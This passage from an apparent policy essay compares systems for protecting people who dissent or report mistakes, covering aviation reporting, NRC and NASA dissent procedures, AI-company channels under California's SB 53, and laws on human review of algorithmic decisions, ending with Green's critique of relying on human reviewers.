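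Some of the missing evidence would be cheap to collect. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer difficult questions for an hour. Some would work alone, some with AI advice, and some with the same advice plus one or two planted errors and immediate feedback. Researchers would compare the groups' reliance on wrong advice and their overall results, to see whether the planted errors and feedback had made people too suspicious of the AI. A benefits agency could run a more relevant version by planting errors in a random half of its offices and auditing, in all of them, the decisions in which staff agreed with the system.

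## Protecting people who disagree

Audits find mistakes weeks or months after they happen. A reviewer often knows sooner, as the caseworker did when he saw the second address. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power have spent decades trying to make it safe for such people to admit their own mistakes or object to somebody else's decision.

### Immunity for people who report their own mistakes

In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began inviting pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others to report mistakes and hazards. They send the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish the people involved. As the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains, NASA removes everything that could identify those people before it shares the information. It passes on names only if a report describes an accident or a crime.

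The FAA doesn't use these reports as evidence against anyone. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine him or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions:

- he broke the rule inadvertently
- the case involves no crime, accident or lack of competence
- the FAA has not found him in violation during the previous five years
- he sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he should have known about it

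NASA stamps the strip of the form with the pilot's name and returns it to him as proof that he reported. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. That is the agency's own claim, but a pilot whose report leaked would have had good reason to complain publicly. The system is well used, with roughly 100,000 reports a year, though some people surely report mainly to gain the immunity.

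A benefits agency could borrow the idea. Suppose a caseworker approves stopping a woman's payment and realises days later that the wages belonged to someone else. Under the present rules he is better off keeping quiet, because nobody is likely to check. With a waiver, he would be safer reporting it. But the agency couldn't offer anonymity as NASA does, because it would need the case number to restore the woman's rent money, and that number would identify him. He would have to rely on the agency's promise not to punish him. The promise also wouldn't cover a caseworker who saw the second address and approved the stop anyway, because that was deliberate.

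EU Regulation 376/2014 goes further by making many reports compulsory. Aviation staff have 72 hours to report a listed type of incident. Employers may not penalise them for what they report, and governments may not bring non-criminal proceedings over an inadvertent breach they learned of only from the report. These protections do not apply if someone acted wilfully or showed a severe disregard for an obvious risk. Each country must name a body to hear complaints of reprisal. Because the law requires many of these reports, the number filed is a poor measure of whether staff trust the protection.

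### A written answer at the nuclear regulator

Unlike either aviation scheme, two procedures at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, oblige a manager to reconsider a decision. An employee can file a "non-concurrence" against a draft document, or a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already adopted (Harrison, 2018, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*).

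Under the NRC (2023) rules for differing professional opinions, a dissenter's objection goes to a panel of knowledgeable employees. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Decision Making* points out that the panel has at least three members and the dissenter may nominate only one, so her allies can't form a majority. A senior manager reads the panel's report and must give her a decision with reasons. If she appeals, either the agency's top staff official or the commissioners must do the same. She can prepare her case during working hours, and her supervisors may not mark her down for filing the objection. But she must carry out the final decision, even if she still thinks it is wrong.

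The Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to decide on an employee's objection within 135 business days and to settle any appeal within another 77, about 42 weeks in total. Managers can approve extensions. The agency can act sooner if an objection seems to involve an immediate danger to the public. Otherwise, the disputed decision may take effect long before the employee gets an answer. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes a 2017 case in which staff objected after the agency had already approved a plant owner's requests.

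An internal study that the NRC released in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) gives unusually detailed evidence about fear of reprisal. In 2015, 77 per cent of staff believed it was safe to speak up, compared with 45 per cent in 1998. But about a third thought that using either procedure harmed a person's career, and about half didn't know whether it did. Some 15 per cent said they would not use the procedures, and 82 per cent of that group, or about one employee in eight overall, feared the consequences.

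Actual reprisals are harder to establish. A 2010 audit confirmed that several people had received lower ratings just after filing a non-concurrence, but the auditors couldn't show that filing was the cause. The NRC's reprisal study concluded that its data did not prove that reprisal was pervasive. The title of Lochbaum (2018), *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, makes a stronger claim than the study supports.

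Staff rarely use either procedure. They may be afraid to, or most may settle their disagreements in conversation, which nobody counts. Harrison adds that filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, so their number doesn't measure whether the procedures work. His review collected more than 400 concerns, and the agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay. Seven years later, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) still recommended faster answers and ways to settle a dispute without escalating it.

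Political pressure has since strained these protections. Grist's *DOGE goes nuclear*, an article based on ProPublica's reporting, says that more than 400 people have left the NRC since President Trump took office. In June 2025 he fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who had spoken out about the agency's independence. The dissent rules don't cover commissioners, but employees who saw the firing could reasonably wonder how well the written rules would protect them.

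In September 2026, two senior Democrats on the congressional appropriations committees asked the NRC for every formal dissent about its current overhaul of safety rules, and for management's replies. Their letter, on the website of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), also asks for the agency's justification for each rule it has materially changed or removed. The second request matters because the dissent procedures require a manager to explain why she is going ahead only if somebody objects.

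### Engineers outside the shuttle programme

After the loss of *Columbia*, investigators recommended that NASA create an engineering authority with its own budget and no responsibility for the launch schedule. NASA's engineering, safety and medical staff now have lines of authority separate from those of the managers who run each mission. When somebody dissents formally, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. They take this document to the next level of both lines of authority, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the head of NASA.

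The procedure was seriously tested in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam could still break off part of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, then head of NASA, overruled them and publicly defended his decision. The two men recorded their objections but did not appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle. *Discovery* returned safely, though one safe flight can't show that Griffin judged the risk correctly. The objections reached the person who could stop the launch, unlike the email Rodney Rocha wrote in 2003 but never sent.

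Less senior engineers may have a different experience. Harrison, who compared several organisations, notes that NASA lets staff dissent anonymously and has an ombudsman, but that its only measure of how well its system works is questions in staff surveys. Outsiders therefore have little basis for saying whether people avoid the system or suffer for using it.

### Objections inside AI companies

AI developers have published much more about how they test their models than about what happens when an employee thinks a release or a training run should stop. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets up an internal group that reviews evidence on dangerous capabilities and safeguards and advises the company's leaders. The company promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. They can also report violations of the framework or concerns about how the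 company applies it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, let staff report violations anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy, and promised a route to the board for complaints about that officer.

Both companies revise these documents often, but the channels in those versions mainly suited an employee who thought the company had broken its own rules. An engineer who accepts that her company followed every rule but still thinks it should stop a training run needs something more like the NRC's procedure, with a named official who must answer her in writing by a set date, and neither document provided this.

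California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, legally protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a "catastrophic risk". Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

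If an employee sues over a reprisal and shows that her warning contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same without the warning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for anonymous warnings.

The law would probably not protect someone for arguing to pause a test while colleagues investigate an odd alert, unless she could connect the alert to a danger on that scale. Employees outside risk work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower laws.

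The table compares what each scheme offers a person who speaks up.

| Scheme | Who responds | Time limit | What the person receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation reports | NASA | No fixed number of days | A stamped receipt |
| EU aviation reports | The employer, which reports its analysis to the authority | 30 days for first results, normally three months for final ones | General feedback to staff |
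| NRC differing opinion | A senior manager, then a higher official on appeal | Goals of 135 and 77 business days | A decision with reasons |
| NASA formal dissent | The next level of management, up to the head of the agency | No fixed number of days | A documented decision |
| SB 53 internal channel | The AI developer | Monthly updates | The status of the investigation and any action taken |

An AI developer could send its monthly updates on time without ever telling the employee why it thinks she is wrong.

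SB 53 does require some explanation from a company that goes ahead. Before a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. It must also publish a framework describing how it uses such assessments to decide whether to release a model. But the law requires no similar public report before a training run, and a company that overrules an employee does not have to record why. When OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, a useful rule would have required them to write down why continuing was safe, in as much detail as a decision to stop would have needed.

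### What the law asks of a human reviewer

Laws on human oversight assign someone whose job includes disagreeing with the system, rather than relying on people who disagree to come forward. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems to make sure that human overseers can understand a system's limits, reject its output and stop it. These duties now apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

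The article's call for awareness of automation bias has some support, because participants in *Check the box!* checked more after a warning about errors. But while the article lets reviewers reject a recommendation, it doesn't limit how burdensome an employer may make doing so.

One part of Article 14 makes it harder to agree with a system than to disagree with it. When a system identifies a person remotely, for example by matching a face on camera to a watchlist, nobody may act on the match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, so a single reviewer can dismiss it. This is sensible if a false match could lead to an arrest. Police and border authorities can be exempt, however, where the law considers the requirement disproportionate.

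Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. If such a decision significantly affects someone, that person has the right to get information about it, contest it and have a human intervene. The Act sets no minimum review time or number of overrides. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites earlier guidance from British and European data protection authorities, which warned that decisions might count as automated if people agreed with an algorithm too often.

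That guidance gives an organisation a legal reason to want some overrides, which could offset the usual pressure to agree with the system. It could also lead managers to ask for a few overrides a month just for appearances. A regulator would learn more by checking whether reviewers opened the files and caught known errors than by counting overrides.

Several US states, including Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana, are also adopting rules for government AI. The opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that such rules focus too much on whether a person can technically intervene. Spatola, a social psychologist, cites his own research, in which people who used software that gave direct answers came to rely on it more and then missed even obvious errors. He wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures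 after long use.

### When an unequal rule protects people

Some laws deliberately make it harder to deny care than to approve it. Since 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, so a health insurer can't leave that decision to software. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial personally. Neither state requires the same review before an insurer approves care.

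These laws resemble the caseworker's rule, but they require extra work for refusing care, whatever the software recommended, while his agency requires it for disagreeing with the software.

| | Extra work under the caseworker's rule | Extra work under the clinician rule |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends refusal, and the organisation refuses | None | A clinician's review |
| Software recommends refusal, but the organisation approves | Written reasons | None |
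| Software recommends approval, and the organisation approves | None | None |
| Software recommends approval, but the organisation refuses | Written reasons | A clinician's review |

The clinician rule makes it easier to disagree with the software than to agree when it recommends refusing treatment. The rule discourages disagreement when the software recommends approval, but the patient then gets the treatment. The Home Office did the reverse with its GPS review tool by requiring officials to get a senior officer's approval for the more lenient device.

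There are good reasons to favour approval here. A patient who is wrongly refused treatment may be too ill to appeal, while an insurer already has a reason to look for wrongful approvals because it loses money on them. Reviewing only refusals also takes much less clinician time. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests, and its software recommends refusing 1,000 of them, 100 wrongly. At ten minutes each, a clinician would need about 167 hours to review the refusals. If she caught 60 of the errors, she would have spent less than three hours for each patient who got the right treatment as a result. Reviewing the 9,000 approvals as well would take another 1,500 hours.

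The rule works only if the clinician examines the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the report is accurate, a doctor's signature on every refusal gave those patients almost no protection. The rule also protects patients less when approval can harm them, as with an unnecessary operation.

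An unequal rule generally protects the person affected if it burdens the decision that would harm her more and whose errors are less likely to be discovered. The caseworker's agency fails this test whenever its software recommends stopping a payment. It could pass by asking caseworkers for reasons whenever they stop a payment, even if the software recommended it, and never when they continue one. This would allow more overpayments, which the agency could look for in its random audits.

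### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green thinks legislators have given human reviewers a job they mostly can't do. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made without human involvement, some require that a person be able to override the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" oversight. He argues that none has good evidence behind it. People often override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse, explanations can lead them to trust wrong advice, and automation bias persists after training.

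His second objection is that oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. He thinks the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to use at all.

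Oversight can also shift blame to junior staff. When Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had himself said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies that supplied the technology more responsible than the officers who used it.

Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing, showing that it suits the decision and is accurate, fair and open to inspection. An algorithm is less likely to suit a decision the more the case calls for individual discretion. If the agency planned to rely on human reviewers, it would also need experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system, showing that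 people could oversee that particular system. The agency could not begin until the public or an elected body approved the plan. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

Before its software could stop anyone's rent money, the benefits agency would therefore have to show that caseworkers could catch a case of mistaken identity. Green's plan would shift the burden of justification from the caseworker who overrides the software in a single case to the agency that wants to use it.

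The best reply to Green is that he may be blaming people for faults in their working conditions. Students in the cockpit experiments caught more errors when they had to answer for all their decisions, and child-welfare staff in Allegheny County followed risk scores less when the scores were wrong. If reviewers miss errors partly because rejecting a recommendation takes so long, a better rule would help them catch more. Green accepts that nobody knows how far oversight can improve. He wants researchers to evaluate measures such as requiring written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override, but these requirements could themselves discourage people from objecting.

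This reply has two limits. The bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied had ample authority to disagree, yet most of them did worse than the algorithm. Better rules can't help much where reviewers don't know which recommendations are wrong. Better reviewers also wouldn't resolve Green's objection to tools he considers unjust even when they are accurate, such as some police uses of facial recognition.

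Institutions make mistakes too, as Australia's Cabinet did with Robodebt and the Dutch parliament did with its childcare benefit law. A council's vote could give the same false reassurance as a reviewer's signature. A council also approves a system only once, but the woman with the common name needs someone to notice a mistake in her file on a particular day.

Green would keep human reviewers where there is evidence that they help, so the two sides disagree mainly about who has the burden of proof. His position is stronger, because an agency that cites its reviewers as a safeguard should know how many errors they catch, and it could find out by giving them test cases before launch. If they caught very few, the agency would have to improve the software, change the reviewers' working rules, or not launch the system.
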